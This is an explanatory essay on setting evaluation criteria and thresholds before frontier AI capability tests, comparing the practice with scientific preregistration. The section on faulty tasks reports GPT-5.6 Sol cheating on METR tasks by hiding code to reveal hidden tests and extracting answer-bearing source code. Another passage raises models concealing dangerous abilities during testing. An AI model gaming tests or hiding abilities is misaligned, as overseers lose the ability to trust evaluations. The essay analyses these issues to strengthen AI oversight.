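# Setting evaluation criteria and risk thresholds before frontier AI test results are known

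## What is decided before a frontier model is tested, and why the timing matters

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as skill at helping someone make a biological weapon, and use the results to decide what to do with the model. A company can decide before testing which tests it will run, how it will score them and which results would count as dangerous, or it can run the tests first and then work out what the scores mean. This order affects how much anyone should trust the conclusion.

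The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which sixteen companies accepted and the policy archive AGORA reproduces, gives a working definition of frontier models as "highly capable general-purpose AI models or systems" that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models. The definition is relative, so a model stops being a frontier model once others overtake it. Frontier models need testing because they are general-purpose. General training can teach a model virology or how to break into computers even if the developer never intended it, and the developer can learn how far these abilities go only by testing the model.

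A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of one such ability. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, describes methods that differ considerably in the resources they need and the strength of the evidence they provide. Automated tests, such as a bank of biology questions, take little time but give a partial picture. Red teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model, takes longer and probes deeper, as do uplift studies, which compare people with and without access to the model.

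Test results affect more than the release date. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI treats research, internal use and external release as separate stages with separate protections: sealed-off test environments during research, close monitoring of internal use, and safeguards against misuse at release. A bad result may therefore call for action well before release, such as stopping a training run or restricting what the developer's own staff can do with the model.

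### Safety frameworks as if-then commitments

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023, and eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's commentary for the research group GovAI. OpenAI published its version, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023.

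Governments helped spread the practice. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the United Kingdom and South Korea secured voluntary commitments from sixteen companies, announced in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each would also set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable unless the company adequately reduces them, and explain how it chose those thresholds. "In the extreme", a company would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds. The text ends with a further requirement: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." More companies had signed by February 2025, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since based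 legal duties on the frameworks.

The core of a framework is a commitment that if a model can do a certain thing, the developer will respond in a certain way. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and described the ideal form of this commitment. Once a measurable sign of risk reaches a trigger value, the developer must have protections of a stated strength in place. If it cannot achieve them, it pauses development or deployment until it can.

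A complete conditional has five parts:

- a capability threshold, meaning a described level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards, a halt or another stated response;
- indicators, the measurable test results that stand in for that ability;
- the tests that produce them;
- the safeguards that the developer must have once a model crosses the threshold;
- a person or body with the authority to decide whether it has.

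An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used the conditional as a release rule. Anthropic could deploy a model if its abilities were far enough from the existing thresholds, or if they had passed one but the company had put the stronger safeguards in place and done a follow-up assessment. In its first policy, Anthropic also committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced in February 2026, no longer has that commitment, though the company still promises to keep its existing protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds.

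OpenAI recently went through the whole sequence with its model Astra. Its framework has a "critical" level for cybersecurity, which a model reaches if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or attack well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. In August 2026 the company said that Astra's early results were strong enough that it could not rule out this level, and it paused work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Several weeks after the first results, and after further tests, the company judged that Astra did meet the threshold and needed stronger safeguards for release, as it announced in *Path to Astra*.

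### A biological-weapons example

The terms risk threshold, capability threshold, indicator and pass criterion are easy to confuse. A developer might, for example, fear that its model could help a person with basic technical training make and release a biological weapon. Developers have reason to investigate this risk. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of such weapons (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026).

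The developer first decides how much risk of harm is too much. It might decide not to accept more than a one-in-ten-thousand chance per year that its model enables an attack killing over a thousand people. (This figure and those below are illustrative.) This limit is a risk threshold, the level of expected harm, combining likelihood and severity, beyond which an activity is unacceptable. Few companies publish a limit this specific. Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve developers they assessed less than 25% on stating one, often because the developers used terms like "severe" or "acceptable" without tying them to a measurable condition.

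Nobody can measure the yearly chance of an attack directly from a model, so the developer works out what the model would have to be able to do for the risk to reach the risk threshold. That ability becomes the capability threshold. In existing frameworks, the usual capability threshold is roughly that the model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy a weapon.

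No one can test that directly either, because the test would be a crime. The developer needs a stand-in, and the Frontier Model Forum describes several. If the model scores consistently below an older one that the developer has already judged safe, no further testing may be needed. If it does not, and experts believe that a lack of laboratory skill holds novices back, the developer can test whether the model helps novices carry out laboratory protocols. The most demanding option is to simulate a core sequence of steps in an attack and have some novices attempt it with the model and some without. The indicator is the difference between the two groups' success rates. If experts think a rise of 25 percentage points would be dangerous, the developer might set its trigger at 10, leaving a safety margin of 15 points. Stelling and colleagues recommend such a margin because dangerous abilities can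 appear unexpectedly.

Even now the developer has not said which results would clear the model. Let 100 novices work without it and 100 with it, and let 20 of the first group succeed and 29 of the second. The difference is 9 points, just under the trigger. With groups this small, though, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true differences that fit the data) runs from about −3 to +21. Three rules, each of which a competent statistician might defend for some purpose, give these verdicts:

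| Rule for clearing the model | Verdict on the same data |
|---|---|
| The observed difference is below 10 points | Cleared |
| The data do not show a statistically clear difference from zero | Cleared |
| The whole confidence interval lies below 10 points | Not cleared |

The pass criterion is the rule a developer chooses in advance for interpreting a test result. Without one, a developer that has published a capability threshold and named its indicator can still decide after the test whether the model passed.

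If the model fails, the developer applies the safeguards. Anthropic's safeguards at this level include classifiers that screen conversations for dangerous content, limits on access, and security controls. Someone also has to apply the rule, and at Anthropic a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance with the policy. In some cases the board of directors and a separate trust must also approve the company's written risk assessment. In many of the twelve frameworks, Stelling and colleagues could not tell who made the final decision or had a veto.

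### Why the criteria should come before the results

The argument for fixing the criteria early starts with the tester's incentives. A developer that tests its own model has usually spent heavily on it and would like to find that it is safe to release. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic has conceded that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare a higher threshold crossed, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. The admission is good evidence, though not quite disinterested, since Anthropic offered it as a reason for loosening the policy. Developers do not always follow this incentive. OpenAI had commercial reasons to keep Astra below its critical level but still declared that the model had reached it.

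A preference for one answer can do harm because test results are often open to interpretation. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026), an Italian news report, reports that, according to Anthropic, the company's biology tests could neither rule out a high risk nor demonstrate one. Interpreting such results requires choices. In the example above, the tester has to choose a statistical rule, decide how to treat novices who gave up halfway, and decide whether a question the model refused to answer counts as one it could not answer.

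Once testers know the scores, they can see where each choice leads, and even honest testers can bias the result. If a score is alarming, they look for a fault in the test and may well find one, because most tests have faults, but if it is reassuring, they don't look. The effect can be large. Suppose a model is over the threshold, and any single way of reading the data has a 20% chance of missing this. A tester who has committed to one reading wrongly clears the model 20% of the time. A tester who tries three independent readings and keeps the most reassuring wrongly clears it about 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). Real readings of one data set overlap, so the true figure would probably fall between the two, but every extra reading raises it.

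If the tester makes those choices before seeing any scores, nobody can yet tell which choice favours release, so a wish for a good result cannot lead the tester to fit the choices to the scores. Scientists register their methods and analysis before collecting data for the same reason. The ordinary meaning of a threshold already includes deciding in advance. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes thresholds as "pre-defined points above which additional mitigations are deemed necessary".

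In one case from British military aviation, people assumed an aircraft was safe before they assessed it. Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, and all fourteen people on board died. The year before, the manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence had completed its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry, which the government published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In the executive summary, reprinted as the *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he found that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" after thirty years of flying had reduced the safety case to a paperwork exercise. The manufacturer left 40% of the hazards open, including the fatal one, which the ministry's team then classed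 as "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave also blamed budget cuts and careless work.

### What early criteria leave unsolved

The argument covers only one way to reach a wrong answer. A developer may choose a bad test in good faith. If novices are stopped by a lack of hands-on laboratory skill, a written virology exam is a poor measure of the danger, even if the developer set the pass mark early and kept to it strictly. Elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability, can also fall short unintentionally. Stelling and colleagues raise the possibility that a model might conceal a dangerous ability during the test. Finally, no criterion applies to a danger that nobody thought to list, and most of the twelve companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks.

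A developer can also choose a convenient threshold before testing. If its previous model produced an 8-point difference, the developer can guess what the next one will produce and set the trigger at 20. The document would still be dated before the test. The Seoul promise to explain how the company decided on its thresholds helps here, because a reader can then ask why the trigger is 20 points and not 10.

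A serious objection to early rules is that they can stop testers from using what they learn as they go. The Frontier Model Forum notes that real assessments often need a more flexible approach than a fixed sequence of tests, and Anthropic has stopped specifying safeguards for distant capability levels because it now thinks that doing so is "overly rigid". The frameworks also keep changing. Anthropic lists eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, the last of which revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The objection is much stronger against rules written years ahead for unseen models than against a rule written a month before a test. If the testers in the novice study discover on the second day that the two groups have been sharing notes, they should act on it. They can still do so with a written plan, and a reader can then see that they changed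 the method after data had started to come in.

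## How preregistration works in science and what it has achieved

Preregistration means recording a study's questions, methods and planned analysis, with a date, before anyone knows the results. Medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance in the early 2000s, and psychologists adopted a similar practice in the following decade. Researchers have now preregistered enough studies for others to check whether the practice changes what scientists report.

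### The problem it answers

Suppose a psychologist compares two groups of people and finds a difference. The usual test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. If that would happen less than 5% of the time, the psychologist calls the result statistically significant. A false positive is a significant result where no real effect exists, and the 5% rule is supposed to limit how often that happens.

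In practice, the false-positive rate can be far higher. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated 15,000 experiments using random numbers, with 20 observations per group and no real effect. They then allowed some of the flexibility researchers commonly have and counted how often at least one of the available analyses was statistically significant.

| Choice left open | False-positive rate |
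|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Report either of two outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 people per group if the first result is not significant | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender or not | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| All four together | 60.7% |

If the four choices were independent risks, the combined rate would be about 36%. The actual rate is higher because the researcher can combine each outcome measure with each sample size, adjustment and set of conditions, which gives dozens of possible analyses.

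The same team ran a real experiment in which 20 students listened to either an instrumental track or the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four". According to their dates of birth, the students who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others, and the difference was statistically significant. The team got this result by using the freedoms in the table, which they call researcher degrees of freedom. These are choices in running, scoring and analysing a study that remain open after the researcher can see the data. Many of them have no right answer. In about 30 psychology articles, the team found that some researchers discarded reaction times under 100 milliseconds as too fast, while others used cutoffs of 150, 200 or 300.

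Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that a researcher can go wrong in this way without cheating, or even trying several analyses. They write T(y; φ) for the result of a test on data y, where φ stands for analysis choices such as which data to exclude and which groups to compare. In a preregistered study, the researcher fixes φ before seeing y. A researcher who is fishing for a result computes the test for many values of φ and reports the best one. Gelman and Loken think the common case is a third one, in which the researcher runs a single test, T(y; φ(y)), but picks it after looking at the data and would have picked another if the data had come out differently.

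In their example, a researcher expects Democrats and Republicans to perform differently on a maths test depending on whether the questions concern health care or the military. If the pattern appears only in men, the researcher can explain that men are more ideological, and if it appears only in women, that women are perhaps more sensitive to context. The researcher can truthfully claim to have run one analysis, but the false-positive rate still exceeds the 5% limit. The problem is worst when effects are small and measurements are noisy.

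Published results often fail when other scientists repeat the work. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), published in *Nature*, covered 274 positive claims from papers of 2009 to 2018. Repeat studies found a statistically significant result in the same direction for 55% of the claims, although most of the repeat studies were large enough to detect an effect of the original size almost every time. Flexible analysis is only one possible reason for the failures. Some of the effects may be real but smaller than the original researchers thought.

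### Three ways to register a study

In ordinary preregistration, a researcher writes a plan, uploads it to a public archive such as the Open Science Framework and then collects the data. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, list what makes such a plan checkable. The archive must date it, keep it permanently and prevent later editing, and readers must be able to tell which document is the final plan. The plan needs to include the hypothesis, the variables and how they will be measured, the sample size, the procedure and the statistical model. A good plan also specifies when data collection will stop. The researcher may still explore the data afterwards, but should label that analysis as exploratory and disclose any departure from the plan. At *Psychological Science*, one of the early journals to award preregistration badges, nobody reviewed the plans.

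Laws in the United States and several other places require clinical trial registration. Researchers enter the trial's design, eligibility rules and outcomes in a public register before the trial starts. They name a primary outcome, the main measure of whether the treatment works, and usually several secondary ones. The American register, ClinicalTrials.gov, keeps earlier versions of each entry, so readers can see any amendment. When the trial ends, researchers should report every registered outcome and explain any change under CONSORT, a reporting standard that 585 journals endorse, according to *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019). Outcome switching means dropping, adding or swapping outcomes without saying so.

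With a Registered Report, the journal decides whether to publish a study before the data exist. The authors submit their reasons for the study, hypotheses, methods and planned analyses, and reviewers criticise these while there is still time to change them. If the journal accepts the plan, it guarantees publication whatever the result, as Wiseman et al. (2019) explain. The Center for Open Science's *Registered Reports* page lists a condition, which is that the authors follow the method they registered. They then collect the data, write up the results and submit the full article for a second review. Because publication doesn't depend on a positive result, the authors have much less reason to look for one.

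### Fewer positive results

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, studied 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. These were all the trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute between 1970 and 2012 that met their criteria. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

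The comparison does not prove that registration caused the fall, as Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge. Registration began for all the trials at once, so anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the fall. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some alternatives, including a shift away from placebo comparisons, since about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods. They could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add, or that the institute's closer involvement in the later trials made a difference.

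The later trials also relied less on indirect measures such as blood pressure or artery width. By a rough count of the outcomes that Kaplan and Irvin list, such a measure was the primary outcome in 16 of the 30 earlier trials and 4 of the 25 later ones. A drug can improve these measures more easily than it can prevent deaths. But among the trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, the share showing a benefit still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21, so the change in outcomes cannot account for the whole drop.

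The best evidence that registration mattered comes from the later trials. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their main measure after seeing the results, nearly half of the trials could have reported a success, which is close to the rate among the earlier trials.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 randomly chosen standard articles. The results supported the article's first hypothesis in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the standard articles. This comparison has a different weakness, because authors choose the format. A scientist who doubts a well-known finding has good reason to prefer a journal that will publish a negative result, so the Registered Reports may have tested hypotheses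 that were less likely to be true.

Even so, the 96% is hard to believe. Scheel pointed out in *Positive result rates in psychology* that psychology's high success rates do not fit with its low statistical power, the chance that a study detects an effect that exists. If every hypothesis were true and every study had 80% power, only about 80% of results would be positive. Selective publication or flexible analysis, both of which a Registered Report restricts, must therefore account for much of the 96%.

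The evidence is weaker for ordinary preregistration, where no journal promises to publish the results. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2024) compared preregistered psychology studies with others. The preregistered studies did better on statistical power and measures of impact, but the team found no robust evidence that preregistration stopped researchers from trying analyses until one gave a significant result or from inventing hypotheses after seeing the results.

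### Plans that researchers did not follow

One likely reason is that many researchers depart from their plans without saying so. Claesen and colleagues collected the 38 plans behind every article that earned a preregistration badge in *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017. They set aside 11 because they could not tell which document was the final plan or because it lacked basic details. In two of the remaining 27 studies, the researchers followed the plan completely, and in one they disclosed every deviation. In the other 24, they did not fully disclose at least one deviation. Thirteen studies had undisclosed changes to the statistical analysis, and 12 had undisclosed changes to the rules for excluding participants.

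These numbers probably make the studies look worse than they were. Claesen and colleagues counted every deviation equally, however small, and some authors explained that they had followed a reviewer's suggestion or thought the detail too minor to mention. The studies also came from the first years of the practice. A later review of gambling research that Claesen and colleagues cite found undisclosed deviations in 13 of 20 studies, and adherence improved between 2017 and 2020.

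Changes to the hypotheses themselves are harder to excuse. *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* compares 459 preregistrations with the articles that followed. In 52% of the studies, researchers left out at least one registered hypothesis, in 57% they added one, and in 18% they changed the predicted direction of an effect.

Medicine has stronger rules, but its trial reports also depart from their registered plans. Goldacre and colleagues compared every trial published in five leading medical journals over six weeks in late 2015 with its protocol or registry entry. They found undeclared discrepancies in 58 of 67 trials. Most concerned secondary outcomes, but 13 trials failed to report at least one prespecified primary outcome. The average report also added more than five outcomes without declaring them as new.

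The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter, although both endorse the standard the trials had broken. Checking a single trial took between one and seven hours. A public register lets outsiders catch outcome switching, but someone has to do the checking, and a journal has to be willing to act on it.

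### The critics and the replies

Some critics think preregistration addresses the wrong problem. In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues (2020) reject two arguments for it. The first is that it repairs statistical tests. They reply that a test is only as informative as the link between the statistical model and the theory behind it, and that preregistration does not strengthen a weak link. The second is that writing a plan makes researchers think harder about their theories, which they see little reason to believe.

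*Why preregistration is not redundant* (2019), a reply to an earlier version of the paper, defends preregistration as harm reduction, a public health term for limiting damage without removing its cause. In *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile*, Nosek and colleagues also make a modest claim, that preregistration reduces flexibility that researchers do not notice and helps readers tell planned work from unplanned. Lakens (2025) observed in lecture slides that some critics reject preregistration for exactly opposite reasons. The point is fair against the critics as a group, but it does not refute any individual argument.

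Szollosi and colleagues are right that preregistration cannot fix a bad theory or a bad measure, but their argument about error rates is weaker. A theory could make preregistration unnecessary only if it determined every choice in the analysis, down to whether a response of 150 milliseconds is too fast to include. Few psychological theories are that precise, so researchers can still make some of those choices after seeing the data.

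In *High replicability of newly-discovered social-behavioral findings is achievable*, Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues (2023) reported that four laboratories had tested 16 new findings using large samples, preregistration and open methods, and that 86% of the replications succeeded. They took this as support for the methods. Bak-Coleman and Devezer, in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, objected that the team had originally set out to study something else and had not preregistered the analyses of replicability, though the article said they had. The criticism was embarrassing because one coauthor was the head of the Center for Open Science, which promotes preregistration. The design was also a poor basis for crediting the methods, because all four laboratories used them, leaving no comparison group.

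*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the article in September 2024 after an investigation of more than seven months. The retraction notice, which Jessica Hullman (2024) quotes in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, lists "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data" among other faults. Hullman, who reviewed the case for the journal, looked for the preregistrations the article claimed for its pilot studies and found only a handful. She now doubts that practices such as preregistration do much to make results reliable.

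The retraction is weak evidence about whether preregistration works when researchers do it, because these researchers had not preregistered their main claim. It does show how much readers trust the word "preregistered". Two reviewers had complained before publication that the article included too little about the pilot studies, and the journal published it anyway. The critics could later prove their case because the project's files were public.

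### Where the analogy with AI testing holds and where it fails

AI developers have the same kind of freedom when they score and interpret their tests, and Gelman and Loken's argument applies to honest evaluation teams too. If psychologists and medical researchers often depart from public plans without saying so, AI developers probably will too, unless an outsider can compare the plan with the full results.

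One large difference from science is that the more dangerous error for a developer is missing a real effect. The 5% rule exists to limit the false positive, which Simmons and colleagues call "perhaps the most costly error" in science. A researcher who runs a small, careless study will usually find no effect and have little to announce, but for a developer that is the welcome result. Suppose the developer in the earlier biological-weapons example registers the ordinary 5% rule for its study of 200 novices. If the model raises their true success rate from 20% to 30%, the test will miss the difference about 63% of the time. The developer could follow its plan exactly and still clear the model, so it needs a rule designed to show that the danger is absent.

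The evidence from science cannot be applied directly to AI developers, because they hope to find no effect. In heart medicine and psychology, researchers reported fewer effects under preregistration, which was an encouraging sign. If advance rules worked equally well on AI developers, they would report dangerous abilities more often. None of the studies above tested for such an increase.

Scientists also have more time to correct errors than AI developers do. The 2026 replication project was still checking claims from 2009, and correcting a false result in psychology can usually wait that long. A developer decides on a release once, often soon after the tests, and people may be harmed before anyone repeats the tests.

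Clinical trials are a closer precedent than psychology because drug companies, like AI developers, have a stake in the products they test. Of the 25 later heart trials that Kaplan and Irvin reviewed, 23 had some industry sponsorship or donated drugs, and 21 of those 23 still found no benefit. But a public institute funded the trials and helped run most of them, whereas an AI developer may design the test, run it and decide what the result means.

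In a Registered Report, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, so researchers aren't rewarded for getting a particular one. Nobody can guarantee an AI developer the same revenue if its model fails an evaluation. Developers can still have outside experts criticise the evaluation plan before testing begins, as Registered Reports also require.

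## The choices left open when an evaluation result is interpreted

In a simulation by Simmons and colleagues, leaving four choices open raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 61%. People who test AI models have more than four such choices, and most come up before the statistical analysis begins. The table lists the choices in a test of a dangerous ability, in order from start to finish. A low score helps to clear the model, so the middle column lists the options that favour release.

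| Choice | Makes the model look less dangerous | Makes it look more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the model | An early one | The finished one |
| Safeguards | On, with refusals counting as failures | Off |
| Elicitation | One plain prompt | Fine-tuning and many trial prompts |
| Tools and memory | None | Everything a user could attach |
| Attempts per task | One | Several, with any success counting |
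| Faulty tasks | Drop doubtful successes | Drop doubtful failures |
| Human baseline | Leading experts | Novices |
| Answers and grading | Open answers, strict grader | Multiple choice, lenient grader |
| Pooling | Average over all subjects | Highest score in any subject |
| Decisive result | The mildest | The most alarming |

Most of these options have a legitimate use. For example, a developer can test the model with its safeguards on to learn what an ordinary user could get from it, or with them removed to learn what a thief could get from a stolen copy.

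### The model and the effort spent on it

Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Testing an early checkpoint leaves time to act on a bad result, but the finished model will usually be more capable. It can also gain abilities after release. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), lists new tools, fine-tuning for a particular field and longer context windows among the changes that may warrant another test.

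Safeguards can hide an ability, because a model that refuses a virology question gets no marks even if it could have answered correctly. When the independent testing organisation METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI provided both the final model and a "railfree" version, which apparently lacked the usual guardrails.

Weak elicitation also lowers the score. AISI tries different prompts and settings, trains the model further on similar tasks, works around the model's safeguards and builds software to support it. AISI still says it has "a long way to go" before it could claim to match what a determined user might achieve. Elicitation can also overstate an ability if testers tune their prompts on the tasks they later score, so AISI uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

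Outsiders can seldom tell how hard a developer tried to elicit a model's capabilities. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against a reporting checklist that McCaslin had helped to write. None of the three reports gave full details of elicitation for any of its chemical and biological benchmarks.

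### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, and it determines what the model can remember and which tools it can use. In the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, models play unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and the score depends on how many actions they need compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results from September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, where a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

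The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning the testers allowed. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, 34 percentage points above its best result on the Standard harness.

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a fair comparison because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface. In July, OpenAI had argued that testers should instead let models keep their reasoning and condense their history, because its own products use these settings. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with both settings enabled.

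OpenAI's argument is better for judging danger, because an attacker would use the model with all the memory the developer offers. But OpenAI was arguing about a benchmark on which it wanted a high score. In a test of whether a model can help with weapons, a developer would have a motive to prefer the Standard harness and could defend that choice as neutral.

Readers can also compare scores from different harnesses without noticing. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as did TNW's own launch coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the comparable score for Astra was 62.7%. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels.

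The number of attempts can have a similar effect. The software developer Simon Willison notes that Astra's score of 99.2% on SRE-Bench, a test of taking compiled programs apart, is for success "within four attempts". If the attempts are independent, its success rate on a single attempt could be as low as 70% (1 − 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.992). Allowing four attempts is reasonable if an attacker could try again unnoticed, but too generous if the first failure would raise an alarm.

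### Faulty tasks and cheating

Testers often find that some tasks were faulty. If they check only the failures or only the successes, they can change the verdict, deliberately or not, even when every exclusion is justified. Suppose a model solves 18 of 40 tasks, or 45%, and the trigger is 50%. If the testers check the failures and drop five because the instructions were unclear, the score rises to 18 out of 35, or 51%. If they check the successes and drop five because the answer was easy to guess, it falls to 13 out of 35, or 37%.

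METR faced a harder version of this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In some tasks it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

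| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The highest estimate, 270 hours, is nearly seven working weeks and about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the lowest estimate roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

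None of these ways of scoring cheating is clearly right. Counting it as failure can understate a model's ability, since the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

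METR had a standard rule before the test and could have published only the 11.3-hour figure, but it gave all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, relying on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

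### The human baseline

Testers often compare a model's score with people's scores, so they have to decide which people to use. AISI chooses experts or non-experts according to the risk it is studying. It also has to decide how much time these people get, whether they can use the internet and whether they have a reason to try hard. Unmotivated people with little time score low, which makes the model look more dangerous by comparison.

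ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public on ARC-AGI-3 and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken, counting only the people who completed it. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48%. Sol's 38.3% on the public games is far below the top of the scale but only about ten points below the estimated average for testers.

Developers can also leave human scores out of the comparison. In its report, Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on its chemical and biological tests only with those of other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The added scores are imperfect because, as Reed and colleagues acknowledge, the experts had answered a harder version of one test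 than the model did.

### Question format and grading in the Gringras study

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured how much several of these choices matter. He tested six leading models on four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, needless refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that organise one or more model calls into a single piece of work. Gringras preregistered the hypotheses, scoring rules and main statistical model, and analysed 60,112 scored responses. None of the benchmarks measures a dangerous ability, so the effects could be larger or smaller in a test of weapons knowledge.

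Two of the scaffolds lowered the pooled safety score by less than one percentage point. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. Map-reduce splits a question into parts and sends them to separate model calls, and it usually lost the answer options of multiple-choice questions. Gringras put the options back for five models on two of the benchmarks, which recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss in four of the models and none in the fifth. Much of the apparent fall in safety may therefore have come from the way the scaffold presented the questions.

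He then gave five models the same 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form.

| What the questions measure | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| Avoidance of social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% |

Switching between multiple-choice and open-ended formats changed most scores by about 5 to 20 points and could change the ranking of the models. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy best in the multiple-choice format, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best in the open-ended one. But a program graded the multiple-choice answers while an AI model judged the open-ended ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the grading.

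Reed and colleagues found a similar shift in a test that does bear on biological weapons. For its o3 report, OpenAI used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test with one correct option per question, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. When the test's makers later asked for every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, though OpenAI's version also used a slightly different set of questions. The easier version made o3 look more capable in absolute terms but no more capable than o1. A developer that requires further testing only when a model beats an older, safe one could use the easier version to avoid that testing.

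Gringras also compared two ways of detecting refusals, a simple program that looked for typical phrases and an AI judge that read the response. The choice of method created, reversed or exaggerated four of his five exploratory findings. For example, 39.3% of the intermediate calls in one analysis leaked information according to phrase matching, but 4.4% did according to the judge. An earlier version of the paper used phrase matching even though the preregistration specified the judge, and Gringras later went back to the registered method.

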